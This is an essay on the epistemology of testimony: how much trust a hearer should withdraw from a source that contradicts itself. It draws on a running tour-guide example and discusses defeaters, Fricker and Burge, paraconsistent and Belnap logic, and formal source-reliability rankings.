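# How far to withdraw trust from a source that contradicts itself

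## The question and the concepts it needs

A source contradicts itself when it makes two claims that cannot both be true. Someone who notices knows that at least one of the claims is false, and must decide how much of the source's other information to believe. The problem comes up with witnesses in court, friends, reference books and, more recently, AI models that describe their own behaviour differently in different conversations.

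A guide shows a visitor round a town and makes ten statements in one morning. She says that the museum is open on Mondays, the castle closes at six, and the market is on Thursdays. She dates the town hall to 1620 and says the stone bridge is older. She adds that the bus to the station leaves from the square, the inn by the station serves the best soup in town, she grew up on Mill Street, and the fountain in the square is dry today. An hour after her first statement, she says that the museum is closed on Mondays.

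The visitor cannot believe both of the guide's remarks about the museum, but it is much less clear how far he should trust the guide's other eight statements. He must also decide whether the contradiction is a reason to doubt the new statements the guide will make tomorrow.

### How much to stop believing, and for how long

The two museum remarks are a *conflicting pair*, meaning that one source made both, they cannot both be true, and the source has withdrawn neither. The visitor can respond in roughly four ways.

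- **Local loss.** He withdraws trust from the conflicting pair and from nothing else. Whether the museum opens on Mondays is an open question again, and he goes on believing the guide about the castle, the bridge and the soup.
- **Domain-wide loss.** He also stops relying on her for claims on the same subject or of the same kind. The castle's closing time and the market day go, because they are facts of the same sort and she may well have them from the same place. The date of the town hall stays. (Where the domain ends is a matter of judgment. The bus could fall on either side.)
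- **Global loss.** He lowers or withdraws his trust in everything she says, down to Mill Street.
- **Blacklisting.** He adopts a standing policy of not asking her, or not believing her, whatever she says next.

These responses differ in how much of the source's content is discounted and for how long, and the two can vary separately. Global loss of trust may be brief. A visitor who sees that the guide has a fever might discount everything she says until she is better. Blacklisting may be narrow, since he could decide never to ask her about opening hours again but still listen to her on other subjects. Unlike the other responses, blacklisting prevents correction. A visitor who has only lost trust in the guide still hears her later statements, and his trust can recover if they all check out. If he has blacklisted her, he either doesn't hear them or doesn't count them, so she can't earn his trust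 back. Blacklisting is a decision about how to behave towards a source, while the other responses are changes in the visitor's estimate of the source's *reliability*, the probability that a claim of a given kind is true when the source makes it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) predicts that victims of false testimony will become less trusting, but only within very narrow limits, partly because they have no other way to get the information they want. This is close to a local withdrawal of trust. It may describe what hearers do, but it is a weak justification for doing it, because a visitor's need for a guide does not make the guide accurate.

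### When a contradiction is genuine

Many apparent contradictions disappear on closer inspection, so a visitor who doesn't check may lose trust in a guide who has said nothing false. Aristotle gives the classic test in *On Sophistical Refutations*, a treatise on arguments that only seem to work. By his test, to refute someone, one must contradict the same attribute, in fact as well as in name, and in the same respect, relation, manner and time. It is therefore consistent to say that two is double one but not double three, or that one thing is double another in length but not in breadth. For statements that a hearer might believe or disbelieve, the test has four conditions.

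Two statements contradict each other only if their words have the same meaning in both. Suppose a tour guide points out the New Bridge and later remarks that the bridge is not new. "New" is part of a name in the first sentence and a description in the second. Loose talk can also make statements seem contradictory. If she says that the castle closes at six and later that the doors shut at five to six, most hearers understand that the first time was approximate.

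To contradict each other, both statements must also concern the same time and circumstances. If the museum opens on Mondays in summer but not in winter, both of the guide's remarks could be true, each with the season left out. Or the museum might open on Mondays only for school parties. Speakers often leave out such qualifications, and the visitor can usually check easily by asking, "In winter too?"

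To contradict herself, the guide must have presented both claims as true. If she puts on a cloak for the evening tour and announces that a drowned monk walks the tower, then says over supper that there are no ghosts, she hasn't contradicted herself, because the announcement was part of a performance and she didn't offer it as information. Jokes and irony are excluded for the same reason. A lie does conflict with an honest statement to the contrary, because a liar presents her claim as true and wants the hearer to believe it.

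Finally, she must not have retracted either claim. A *retraction* is an open withdrawal of an earlier assertion. If the guide says, "The museum opens on Mondays. No, sorry, I was thinking of the castle, the museum is closed on Mondays," her claims are incompatible but are not a conflicting pair, because she now stands behind only one of them and the visitor knows which. She has still made a mistake, either in the original remark or in the correction, and he may reasonably remember that. But he has also learned that she noticed a problem, where she thinks it lay and, in this case, what caused it.

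Saying the opposite an hour later does none of this. The guide may have looked up the hours in the meantime and now have them right, or she may have forgotten her first remark, or she may just give whatever answer comes to mind. The visitor cannot tell which, so the two remarks still conflict even if she has privately corrected herself. He can ask her about it, and if she withdraws one of the remarks, they no longer conflict.

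### Self-contradiction and outside evidence

The visitor learns less from catching the guide in a contradiction than he would from catching her in a falsehood by other means. Suppose she had said only that the museum opens on Mondays, and he had walked there on a Monday and found the door locked, with a notice giving Monday as closing day. He would then know which of her claims was false and that the museum is closed on Mondays. From the contradiction alone, he learns that something she said is false, but not whether the museum opens on Mondays.

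Locke, in *Of Probability*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, listed the consistency of a story's parts and contrary testimony from other people as separate things a hearer should weigh when judging testimony.

Sometimes a hearer has only the speaker's own words to go on. Barns (1960), a judge on a Florida appeal court, dealt with such a case in *Central Mutual Insurance Company v. Newman*. A dealer in closed-out merchandise had claimed on his insurance for four pieces of jewellery, which he said had disappeared around the time of a business trip to Atlanta. At trial he testified that he had heard about the Atlanta businesses over lunch at Wolfie's, but in an earlier sworn statement he had said the lunch was at the Great Gables. He alone knew nearly all the facts of the loss, so the insurer had nobody who could contradict him, and it offered his earlier statements as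 evidence. The trial judge refused to admit them, and the appeal court ruled that he should have.

Barns relied on two standard American treatises on evidence. Wigmore's explains the method in much the same way as one would for the guide. The method compares the witness's two statements, and since both cannot be correct, the witness must have been wrong at least once. This reveals what Wigmore calls "some undefined capacity to err", which might be dishonesty, bias, poor observation or bad memory. McCormick's adds that the method casts doubt on both statements, without assuming that the one in court is false and the earlier one true. Comparing them does not establish where the lunch took place, or even whether there was one.

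Outside evidence may itself be wrong. Locke tells of a Dutch ambassador who informed the king of Siam that water in Holland sometimes grew hard enough in winter to bear an elephant. The king had believed the ambassador's other strange stories because he took him for a sober and fair man, but to this one he answered, "Now I am sure you lie." The ambassador was telling the truth, and the king's lifelong experience of water had misled him. A hearer who relies on a contradiction avoids this particular risk, because he needs to have heard and understood both statements correctly but doesn't need to know anything about the subject.

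The contradiction is therefore evidence only about the speaker. Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, a philosophical paper on when one may believe what one is told, recommends keeping evidence about a claim apart from evidence about the person who makes it. When someone says something hard to believe, the hearer should weigh its implausibility against the trust the speaker had already earned, without first lowering that trust because of the claim. The separation is easy with the museum remarks, because the visitor has learned something about the guide but nothing about the museum.

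### Testimony, entitlement and defeaters

Philosophers use "testimony" for more than statements made in court. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* counts any occasion on which one person tells something to another. All ten of the guide's statements qualify, but her behaviour does not. If she leads the visitor past the museum on a Monday without slowing down, he has some evidence that it is closed, but she has not told him so or asked him to take her word for it. If she also said that the museum was open, her behaviour would fit badly with her statement, but he would still not have a conflicting pair.

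When the guide says that the bus leaves from the square, the visitor normally believes her and goes there. He has what philosophers call an *entitlement*, the standing to believe something without first proving it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* compares this to the right to vote, which a citizen has without earning it and possibly without knowing about it. The article discusses the philosopher Tyler Burge, who holds that people are entitled, other things being equal, to rely on perception, memory and the word of others. Philosophers disagree about where the entitlement to believe others comes from, but on both main views in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, the hearer keeps it only while he has no good reason for doubt.

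A *defeater* is a consideration that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, following the philosopher John Pollock, distinguishes two main kinds. A *rebutting defeater* is a reason to think that the belief is false. For example, someone who thinks she sees a sheep in a field gets a rebutting defeater when the farmer tells her that there are no sheep there. An *undercutting defeater* is a reason to think that the ground for the belief does not support it. For example, a visitor to a factory sees widgets that look red, and then the superintendent tells him that red lamps are shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but their looking red is no longer a reason to think so.

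The notice on the museum door is a rebutting defeater for the claim that the museum opens on Mondays. If the visitor instead learns that the guide arrived last week and gets the opening hours from a ten-year-old leaflet, he has an undercutting defeater. The hours may not have changed since the leaflet was printed, but her word is now a poor reason to believe anything about them.

The conflicting pair works in both ways at once. The two museum remarks rebut each other, since each is a reason to think the other false. Neither is a reason to think that the town hall dates from some year other than 1620. So if the contradiction damages the statement about the town hall at all, it must do so by undercutting, that is, by making the guide's word a worse ground for beliefs of that sort. Someone who favours local loss thinks that the undercutting affects only what the guide says about the museum,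 while someone who favours global loss thinks that it extends to what the guide says about Mill Street. Intermediate views are also possible, because a defeater can be partial and leave a belief justified, but less so than before.

### Competence and sincerity

How far the undercutting reaches depends a good deal on what went wrong, which may be a failure of sincerity or of competence. Fricker defines a speaker as trustworthy in a single utterance if she is both *sincere*, meaning that she believes what she asserts, and *competent* on the point, meaning that if she sincerely asserted it on that occasion, it would be true. A guide who believes last year's timetable is sincere but not competent. If she knows the museum is closed but sends visitors there because the café next door pays her a commission, she is competent but not sincere.

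An utterance that passes both tests is true, so at least one of the two museum remarks failed a test. The contradiction alone does not show which test it failed. Fricker thinks that hearers can often detect insincerity from a speaker's manner, but that honest error is harder to spot without some knowledge of the speaker's abilities. The claim about insincerity may be too hopeful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from social psychology that people are not very good at telling when a particular piece of testimony is false, though it also cites work to the contrary.

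Fricker's definition applies to utterances, so a person who is often wrong can still be trustworthy on a given point. She observes that someone notoriously inaccurate about many things may still be right about what she had for breakfast or whether she has a headache. The guide's remarks about Mill Street and the dry fountain are similarly easy to get right. If her mistake about the museum came from an old timetable, the visitor should also doubt what she says about the castle and the market, and perhaps the bus. He has hardly any reason to doubt what she says about the street where she grew up. If the mistake came from a commission, the castle hours she gave may be correct, and he has more reason to wonder whether she is paid to praise the soup. Until he knows which it was, he has some reason to be a little wary of both groups of statements.

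## What follows logically when a source contradicts itself

Very little follows from the guide's two remarks about the museum. If both concern the same Mondays, one is true and the other is false. If she had instead said that the museum opens at nine and later that it opens at ten, both remarks could be false, because it might open at half past nine. When two claims cannot both be true, it follows only that at least one of them is false.

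One of the two contradictory statements is true and the other is false, but the contradiction implies nothing about the guide's other eight statements. She could be right about anywhere from one to nine of the ten. To get from "one of the museum remarks is false" to "the date of the town hall is doubtful", the visitor needs a further premise that connects the two subjects, for instance that the guide got all her facts from one leaflet.

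Logicians have built several formal systems for reasoning from conflicting information. Some assess only the statements, while others also assess the source. The systems differ widely on how far the loss of trust should spread, and in most of them the answer comes from a choice the designers made before the system received any information.

### Why a reliable source can be inconsistent

Suppose a source makes 100 claims, each with a 99% chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all 100 are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the source has more likely than not said something false. With 1,000 claims, the chance that all are true falls to about one in 23,000, although each claim is just as reliable as before. A hearer who knows this has excellent reason to believe each claim, but also good reason to believe that at least one is false.

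Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, describes an author whose book contradicts itself. The author believes every statement in the book, but the preface admits that the book contains mistakes, because readers and reviewers found mistakes in the author's earlier books. The statements and the admission cannot all be true, yet Makinson finds the author "rational though inconsistent". His tentative solution is that each of the author's beliefs is rational, but the set of them is not. He concedes the unwelcome result that the author would have to change some beliefs to have a rational set, though his argument does not identify which ones.

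In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, Makinson (2012) describes the rule for joining separate conclusions into one as "lossy" when the conclusions are uncertain. The drop from 99% to 37% shows how much probability can be lost. The visitor rarely needs to join the guide's statements. To catch the bus, he only needs her to be right about the bus. If she ended the morning by saying, "I'm bound to have got something wrong today," her statements could no longer all be true, but he would have no reason to trust any one of them less.

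No two of the author's statements conflict, and withdrawing any one of them would make the rest consistent, whereas the museum guide made two conflicting statements on one subject. Even a highly reliable source can do that if people ask it about the same things more than once. Suppose someone asks a source 100 yes-or-no questions, twice each, and each answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The two answers to a question will differ with probability 2 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 2%. Over 100 questions, the source will contradict itself about twice on average, and it has about an 86% chance of doing so at least once.

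The assumption of independence matters because a guide who reads the museum's hours off an old leaflet will give the same wrong answer every time. She will be less accurate than this source but will never contradict herself. The arithmetic shows only that people who contradict themselves need not be less accurate about other things. Whether they are in fact less accurate has to be tested by experiment.

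### Explosion

In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction, a rule logicians call *explosion*. The guide said both that the museum is open on Mondays and that it is not. From the first claim, it follows that either the museum is open on Mondays or the castle is in France, because an "or" statement is true if either half is. The second claim rules out the first half, so the castle is in France. The same steps would prove any other statement.

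The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) credits this proof to William of Soissons, a twelfth-century logician. In the late fifteenth century, logicians at Cologne rejected its last step, which rules out one half of an "or" statement and infers the other. Explosion became orthodox only when logic took a mathematical form towards the end of the nineteenth century.

Explosion is hopeless as advice to a hearer. A visitor who followed it would have to believe every claim, including both that the bus leaves from the square and that it doesn't. Distrusting the guide would leave the visitor with fewer beliefs, so explosion isn't even an extreme form of distrust.

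A defender of classical logic can fairly reply that the rule concerns what follows from a set of premises, not what anyone should believe. When the visitor sees that his premises imply that the castle is in France, he should give up a premise, but he still has to decide which. The reply also assumes that he has noticed the contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses computers that draw inferences from large stores of information, where typing errors and conflicting sources make hidden contradictions common and no general procedure can find them all. A computer that reasoned classically from such a store could give a nonsensical answer to a question unrelated to the error.

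People reason from inconsistent information without inferring everything from it. Bohr's theory of the atom had electrons orbiting without giving off energy, but it also included Maxwell's equations, which imply that an orbiting electron must give off energy. Physicists used the theory anyway and did not infer whatever they liked from it. Logics without explosion, the principle that a contradiction entails every statement, are called *paraconsistent*, and there are many of them.

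### Belnap's four values

One of the best-known answers came from the American logician Nuel Belnap, who asked in the 1970s how a computer should reason when people have told it conflicting things. Omori and Wansing (2019) explain in *New Essays on Belnap-Dunn Logic* that each statement takes one of four values, depending on whether the computer has been told only that the statement is true, only that it is false, both, or neither. If the computer has been told both that a museum is open and that it is closed, the value "both" records those reports and does not mean that the museum is open and closed at once.

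Suppose the visitor keeps his notes this way. He gives "the castle closes at six" the value true and "the museum is open on Mondays" the value both. He gives "the town has a swimming pool" the value neither, because the guide has not mentioned one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth Values* gives tables for finding the values of longer statements. If a statement has the value both, so does its denial. "The museum is open on Mondays and the castle closes at six" also has the value both, since the visitor has heard each half affirmed and one half denied.

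He may reason from any statement whose value is true or both, and a valid inference must lead to another such statement. Explosion fails this test because the two museum remarks have the value both, but "the castle is in France" has the value neither. The proof breaks down at the step that the Cologne logicians rejected. He has heard both that the museum is open and that it is not, so the denial does not let him rule out that it is open.

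Giving up that step rules out many harmless inferences. If the guide says that the ticket office is in the square or by the bridge, and adds that it is not in the square, the visitor should be able to conclude that it is by the bridge. Belnap's logic doesn't allow this inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a family of *adaptive* logics, which the logician Diderik Batens pioneered, that allow it as long as no contradiction turns up. If the guide later said that the office was in the square, the visitor would withdraw his conclusion about the bridge and keep those that did not depend on the guide's denial.

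With Belnap's logic, then, the visitor loses only the guide's information about the museum. Fitting, in *Negation As Refutation*, uses the same four values in computer programs so that inconsistencies "remain localized". But the contradiction doesn't show that the loss should be local. Belnap gave values to statements, not sources, so the visitor's notes can't record an opinion of the guide. The notes would look the same if the guide had said that the museum was open and a shopkeeper had said that it was closed. If the guide also contradicted herself about the castle, the market and the bus, each of these would get the value "both", and the visitor would still record the guide's next remark as true.

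Even the containment is imperfect. "The museum is open on Mondays or the town has a swimming pool" gets the value "true" rather than "both". The visitor has heard the first half affirmed, but the whole statement counts as denied only if both halves are, and he has heard nothing about a pool. The statement therefore looks as sound as the castle's closing time, although its only support is one side of a contradiction.

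The four values also assume that each source simply affirms or denies things. But the guide might report a contradiction without contradicting herself, by saying, "The leaflet says open and the notice says closed." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Truth Values and Multilattices* shows that a computer needs 16 values to track such reports from other computers, one for each way of combining Belnap's four.

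### Keeping as much as consistency allows

In 1970 the logicians Rescher and Manor proposed that a reasoner with inconsistent premises should remove no more than necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains their proposal in terms of *maximal consistent subsets*. Such a subset is a consistent set of premises that would become inconsistent if any of the other premises were added. The guide's ten statements have two such subsets, each containing one of the two museum remarks and the other eight statements.

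Rescher and Manor's rule lets the visitor conclude anything that follows from at least one selection. He may conclude that the museum is open on Mondays, and separately that it is closed, but he may not combine the two. This doesn't help him decide whether to walk there. *Belief Merging by Source Reliability Assessment* (Liberatore, 2016) more cautiously keeps only what follows from every selection. The visitor then keeps the eight other statements and loses both remarks about the museum, which is local loss.

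The visitor can lose more if the guide's statements are logically connected. Suppose the guide had added that the museum and the castle open on the same days, and that the castle is open on Mondays. These four statements have three maximal selections. One contains "the museum is open on Mondays" and both additions. The other two each contain "the museum is closed on Mondays" and one of the additions. No statement appears in all three, so under the cautious rule the visitor loses all four, although the guide contradicted herself only about the museum.

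This spread depends only on what the statements mean, regardless of where the guide got them. The castle's closing time may come from the same old leaflet as the museum's hours, but it is compatible with either of the guide's remarks about the museum, so the visitor keeps it. To doubt it, he would have to add a premise about the leaflet.

The method is also charitable to the source by definition. Each of the two original selections treats nine of the guide's ten statements as true, the most that the contradiction permits, but the visitor has no evidence that the guide is that accurate. With the book and its preface, the same method is far too harsh. A book of 100 unrelated claims and a preface admitting an error have 101 maximal selections, each leaving out a different statement. None of the book's claims appears in every selection, so a reader who followed the cautious rule would accept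 none of them, though each is 99% likely to be true.

### Rating the source as a whole

Liberatore goes further than sorting statements and tries to work out which sources are reliable. One of his examples is a Wikipedia article about Porchesia, supposedly a Mediterranean island with 300,000 inhabitants, which stayed up for ten months before editors discovered that the island did not exist. He remarks that the user who wrote it does not deserve much trust on other additions. This global loss of trust seems right for a hoaxer, but his formal system assumes it, because it gives every source a single level of reliability. He also assumes that no source contradicts itself, and suggests splitting a source of mixed reliability into two. The visitor would then have to treat the guide as one person before she changed her answer and another person afterward, and would lose his evidence that one speaker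 had contradicted herself.

Cholvy, Perrussel and colleagues (2015), in *Consistency-Based Reliability Assessment*, do allow for self-contradiction. They consider a hearer who knows nothing about a group of sources except what each has said, together with some background facts that the hearer takes as certain. The hearer ranks the sources by the contradictions in their reports, and the ranking must satisfy seven postulates:

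1. It compares every source with every other, and ties are possible.
2. It depends on the logical content of the reports and not on their wording.
3. The wording of the background facts makes no difference either.
4. A source that says nothing, or only what is true by logic alone, does not affect how the others rank.
5. If all the reports are consistent with one another and with the background facts, all the sources rank equally.
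6. If they are not, a source with no part in any contradiction ranks at least as high as every source that has a part in one.
7. If two or more sources conflict, and the conflict would disappear if any one of them dropped out, then one of them ranks strictly below the others.

The postulate about wording has a severe consequence for sources that contradict themselves. Cholvy and colleagues treat everything a source says as one long report. In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so all contradictory reports have the same content. A guide who contradicts herself once in ten statements must therefore get the same rank as one who contradicts herself on every subject. Explosion still affects the visitor's opinion of the guide, even though it no longer affects what he believes about the town.

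Cholvy and colleagues assign blame for a contradiction using the *Shapley value*, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it. Their simplest measure of inconsistency is 0 for a consistent set of reports and 1 for an inconsistent one. If the sources join a conversation one at a time, each source's blame is the inconsistency it adds when it joins, averaged over every possible order. Two sources, *a* and *b*, can join in only two orders.

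| Order of joining | *a* says *p* and not-*p*, *b* says *q* | *a* says *p*, *b* says not-*p* |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, then *b* | *a* adds 1, *b* adds 0 | *a* adds 0, *b* adds 1 |
| *b*, then *a* | *b* adds 0, *a* adds 1 | *b* adds 0, *a* adds 1 |
| Average blame | *a* 1, *b* 0 | *a* ½, *b* ½ |

When sources are added one at a time, a source that contradicts itself introduces the contradiction whenever it is added, so it bears all the blame. When two sources contradict each other, the contradiction appears only once the second is added, and each source comes second in one of the two possible orders.

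Larger groups allow finer distinctions in blame. In one of their examples, which roughly fits the town, the hearer knows the fountain is dry. One informant says the castle has a moat and the market is on Thursdays, another says only that the market is on Thursdays, a third says it isn't on Thursdays, and a fourth says the fountain is running. The first two get 1/12 of the blame each, the third gets 3/12, and the fourth, who is wrong about the fountain, gets 7/12. The third informant gets more blame for being outnumbered, even though the majority may be mistaken.

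On this measure, contradicting oneself is as bad as contradicting a known fact, because either way the source's report is inconsistent even without considering any other source. The visitor learns more from the notice on the museum door than from the guide's change of answer, but the guide is equally at fault in both cases.

Cholvy and colleagues rank sources by blame. They place the most blameworthy source below the remaining ones, set aside the contradictions it took part in, and repeat the process until no contradictions are left. If one of two sources contradicts itself and the other is consistent, the inconsistent one ranks lower. This result comes from the procedure for assigning blame, since none of the seven postulates requires it. One postulate allows a tie between the two, and the only one that requires a strict difference applies to conflicts between sources.

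That last postulate also causes a problem when *a* says *p* and *b* says not-*p*. The two are equally to blame, but one has to rank lower. Cholvy and colleagues choose which one by an arbitrary fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. They defend the postulate by arguing that nobody can believe two contradictory claims equally strongly. But a hearer can suspend judgement on both, as a visitor with two conflicting reports about a museum sensibly would. The visitor has no reason to think less of the informant whose name comes first in the alphabet.

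This system lowers trust in a source on every topic because it ranks only whole sources. The contradiction determines which source drops in the ranking, but it could not have lowered the guide's standing on opening hours alone. *Using inconsistency measures for estimating reliability* (Cholvy, Perrussel and Thévenin, 2017) shows how to combine rankings based on different measures of inconsistency, but the result is still a ranking of whole sources.

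A low rank may change very little in practice. A rank only compares sources, so a visitor with one guide learns nothing from it. If he has several guides, he still needs a rule for using the ranking. Cholvy and colleagues describe a rule from earlier work in which a hearer accepts what a lower-ranked source says unless a higher-ranked source contradicts it. Under this rule, the visitor would keep believing the guide about the soup until someone with a higher rank recommended a different inn.

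### Expertise on a subject

People usually trust a speaker on some subjects and not on others. *Belief Revision and Trust* (Hunter, 2014) gives the example of a doctor who tells a patient that he has a throat infection and that the jewel in his necklace is not a diamond. The patient should believe the diagnosis and ignore the remark about the jewel. In Hunter's system, the patient trusts the doctor to tell whether he is sick, but not whether a jewel is a diamond. He accepts only the part of each report that depends on distinctions he trusts the doctor to make.

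This is the right way to represent trust, but Hunter leaves aside how the patient came to trust the speaker, so the patient cannot learn anything about the speaker from a contradiction. If the visitor trusts the guide on museum hours, he has to accept both of her remarks, even though they cannot both be true. If he doesn't trust her on museum hours, neither remark changes his beliefs. Hunter introduces degrees of trust so that the most trusted of several speakers can prevail, but this does not help when one speaker makes two conflicting remarks on the same point.

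*Who's the Expert?* (Singleton and Booth, 2022) models how a hearer can work out a source's expertise from its reports. A source is an expert on a claim if, in any possible situation, it can tell whether the claim is true. Singleton and Booth assume that sources are honest and make false reports only where they lack expertise. In their example, a blood test shows that a patient has a condition that Dr A had said he did not have. Dr A is therefore not an expert on that condition, so the hearer may side with Dr B when the two doctors disagree about whether a second patient has it.

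The same reasoning works without a blood test when a source contradicts itself. The guide said both that the museum is open on Mondays and that it isn't. If she were an expert on whether it is open on Mondays, both of her reports would be true, because an expert's reports are true. This is impossible, so she is not an expert on that question. Here the loss of trust follows from the contradiction, given the assumptions about honesty and expertise.

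How far the loss extends is less clear. Singleton and Booth also assume that expertise on a claim is the same in every case to which the claim applies, as Dr A's is for every patient. The visitor could treat "it is open on Mondays" as one claim that applies to the museum, the castle and the public baths. The guide's contradiction about the museum would then prove that she is not an expert on Monday opening at any of them, and the loss would be domain-wide. Or he could treat the Monday opening of each building as a separate claim, and the loss would be limited to the museum. The proof is the same either way, so how far the loss extends depends on how he divided up the subject before she spoke.

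The loss is also permanent. This system treats the guide's lack of expertise on *x* as knowledge, and nothing a source says later can remove knowledge. She could be right about the museum every day for a year without becoming an expert on it, because the standard is infallibility, which even a source that is right 99% of the time doesn't meet.

A visitor who believed only what strictly follows from the assumptions would not have believed the guide's eight other statements even before the contradiction. Singleton and Booth therefore consider more generous methods, which credit each source with as much expertise as its reports allow. The results depend on how one measures expertise. One method counts the basic claims on which the source is an expert. Under this method, the visitor stops treating the guide as an expert on the claim about the museum after she contradicts herself, but still treats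 her as an expert on the other eight claims, so he still believes all eight statements.

A second method counts how many possible situations the source can tell apart. Under this method, a single contradiction can discredit everything else the source has said. Take just the museum and the castle. Since the guide has said both things about the museum, there must be some situation that she cannot tell from the real one and in which the museum's Monday hours are the opposite. She may be unable to tell "museum open, castle closes at six" from "museum closed, castle closes at six", or from "museum closed, castle closes at some other time". Each explanation removes one distinction, so the method gives the visitor no reason to prefer either. In the second case the castle may well not close at six, so he can no longer believe that it does. The same reasoning applies to her other seven statements,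 because two situations that she confuses can differ in every respect, so he can no longer believe any of the eight.

Singleton and Booth find the same contrast in an example where a source reports not-*p* and *q*, and a reliable observation shows that *p* is true. The hearer keeps *q* if he counts claims and drops it if he counts distinctions.

Counting claims seems more natural for a guide who has forgotten one fact. A guide could also mix up two situations that differ in every respect, for example by switching halfway through the morning to a leaflet for another town, though this is a stranger kind of error. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on a guess about how the source goes wrong, which the contradiction alone does not show.

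The system assumes that all sources are honest, so the possible guesses do not include dishonesty. A visitor cannot express a suspicion that the café is paying the guide, or a moderate degree of trust in her. He can only believe that she is an expert on the museum, believe that she isn't, or leave the question open. Singleton and Booth leave finer degrees for later work. Once a guide has contradicted herself, the system treats her the same whether she is right about the museum 99 times in 100 or tosses a coin.

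## How a hearer's entitlement to believe is lost

The visitor believed what the guide said about the castle and the bus without checking either claim. Philosophers disagree about what entitled him to believe her, so they also disagree about what entitlement he loses when she contradicts herself.

### Burge's default and Fricker's monitoring

Tyler Burge's 1993 paper *Content Preservation* gives the more permissive answer. Under his *acceptance principle*, a person may accept anything that he understands and that someone presents as true, unless he has stronger reasons not to. Herbert's *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge* (2025) quotes Burge's later explanation that these reasons must be available to the hearer, who need not rule them out in advance. If a passing lorry keeps the visitor from hearing the guide contradict her first remark about the museum, the visitor may go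 on believing that remark, although the rest of the group, who heard the contradiction, no longer may.

Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, explains how, on Burge's view, entitlement can survive a speaker's errors. Someone taken in by an optical illusion was still entitled to trust his eyes, because they work properly and are reliable in normal conditions. Similarly, hearers are still entitled to believe a generally reliable speaker who lies or makes a mistake once. They are even entitled to believe a habitual liar, unless they have reason to think conditions are abnormal.

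A visitor who has noticed the contradiction has a reason to doubt both museum remarks, because each counts against the other. He has no other reason to prefer either, so he is no longer entitled to believe either one by default. He is probably still entitled to believe the other eight statements. Occasional mistakes happen even in normal conditions, so one mistake is weak evidence that conditions have stopped being normal.

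Burge derives the default from the nature of reason. Speech that makes sense is a sign of a rational speaker, and the hearer may presume that a rational speaker is a source of truth. If the guide said in one sentence that the museum was open and closed, the visitor might wonder whether she was making sense at all. Contradictory remarks an hour apart raise no such worry, since a rational person can forget or be misinformed. Graham grants the acceptance principle but argues that Burge fails to derive it from the nature of reason.

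Fricker rejects any general right to trust speakers without assessing them. She thinks a hearer must monitor each speaker throughout the conversation for signs of insincerity or incompetence. People mostly do this without thinking, but the hearer must be disposed to notice any such signs and respond to them.

On Fricker's view, a hearer who is monitoring a speaker may still assume that the speaker is sincere until he notices something suspicious. He may assume the speaker is competent only on subjects that people nearly always get right, such as their own names, where they work, or familiar objects in front of them. On subjects where people often go wrong, he needs to know something about this speaker's abilities. Fricker bases these permissions on how people behave, and she accepts that they would lapse in a community where people behaved differently.

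Her view therefore divides the guide's statements into two kinds before any contradiction occurs. The visitor may take the guide's word about Mill Street and the dry fountain almost as he would take anyone's. He has no such default for opening hours, and believes her about those because guides usually know them. When she contradicts herself about the museum, she weakens that reason, and he has no other reason to believe her about the castle or the market. He should stop relying on what she said about both until he knows more.

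The two views also differ on what it takes to restore trust. On Burge's principle, the visitor needs only to lose his reason for doubt. If the guide withdraws one of her remarks and nothing else seems wrong, he is again entitled by default to believe the other. On Fricker's view, he should work out why the guide said what she did. Fricker thinks a hearer's main task is to construct enough of a theory of the speaker to explain the utterance, and that a good explanation should outweigh a simple count of past successes and failures. If he learns that the guide read the winter column of the museum's timetable by mistake, and that the castle keeps the same hours all year, he can rely on her about the castle again. Her record is no better, but he now knows that this mistake could not have affected what she said about the castle.

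### Whether hearers need to monitor

Critics doubt that monitoring does any good. Herbert argues that social norms make honest statements far more common than dishonest ones, so a hearer who accepted everything would usually end up with true beliefs. He also cites experiments on detecting deception to argue that even where monitoring is reliable, blind trust would be too. Monitoring is therefore redundant if it matters only because it makes beliefs reliable. *Against Credibility* (2012) also rejects the monitoring requirement, arguing that it does not fit the evidence about how speakers and hearers interact.

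These objections are much weaker once a hearer has noticed a contradiction. A high general rate of honesty cannot make both museum remarks true, and it is little evidence of how often people make honest mistakes. To notice the contradiction, the visitor only has to remember what the guide said an hour ago, which takes no skill at reading faces. Burge would agree with Fricker that the visitor now has a reason to doubt the two remarks taken together.

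They still disagree about a hearer who should have noticed but didn't. Herbert describes the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's example of Polyanna, who believes whatever anyone tells her, even when she has good reason not to. Goldberg thinks her beliefs are unjustified even when the speaker is trustworthy. He suggests that ordinary hearers avoid such gullibility by constantly and unconsciously checking whether what they hear fits what they already believe. A visitor who does this will catch the guide's second remark if he remembers the first. Polyanna would believe that the museum was open, and an hour later that it was closed, without sensing a problem.

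Under Burge's principle, she could keep her entitlement if a reason counts as available only when the hearer has recognised it. That seems too generous, since both remarks are in her memory and she only needs to put them together. But a hearer who must always look out for reasons to doubt is not much better off than one who must assess every speaker. Fricker makes this point against adding a duty of alertness to a right to trust, because the duty takes away the freedom from checking that the right was supposed to give.

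### When a false claim counts against the speaker

On both views, the visitor has lost the museum remarks. To doubt the other eight, he needs an argument that runs from a false statement to an unreliable speaker. It can be put like this:

1. At least one of the two museum remarks is false.
2. The guide made both, so something she relied on in making them led her to say something false.
3. Her word is therefore a worse ground than the visitor had supposed for any other claim she made by relying on the same thing.

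The first step follows because the two remarks rebut each other. The second follows because the guide made both remarks, so the visitor can blame only her or whoever informed her. If a shopkeeper had contradicted her instead, the visitor could blame the shopkeeper, and the second step would fail. The argument's conclusion is an undercutting defeater.

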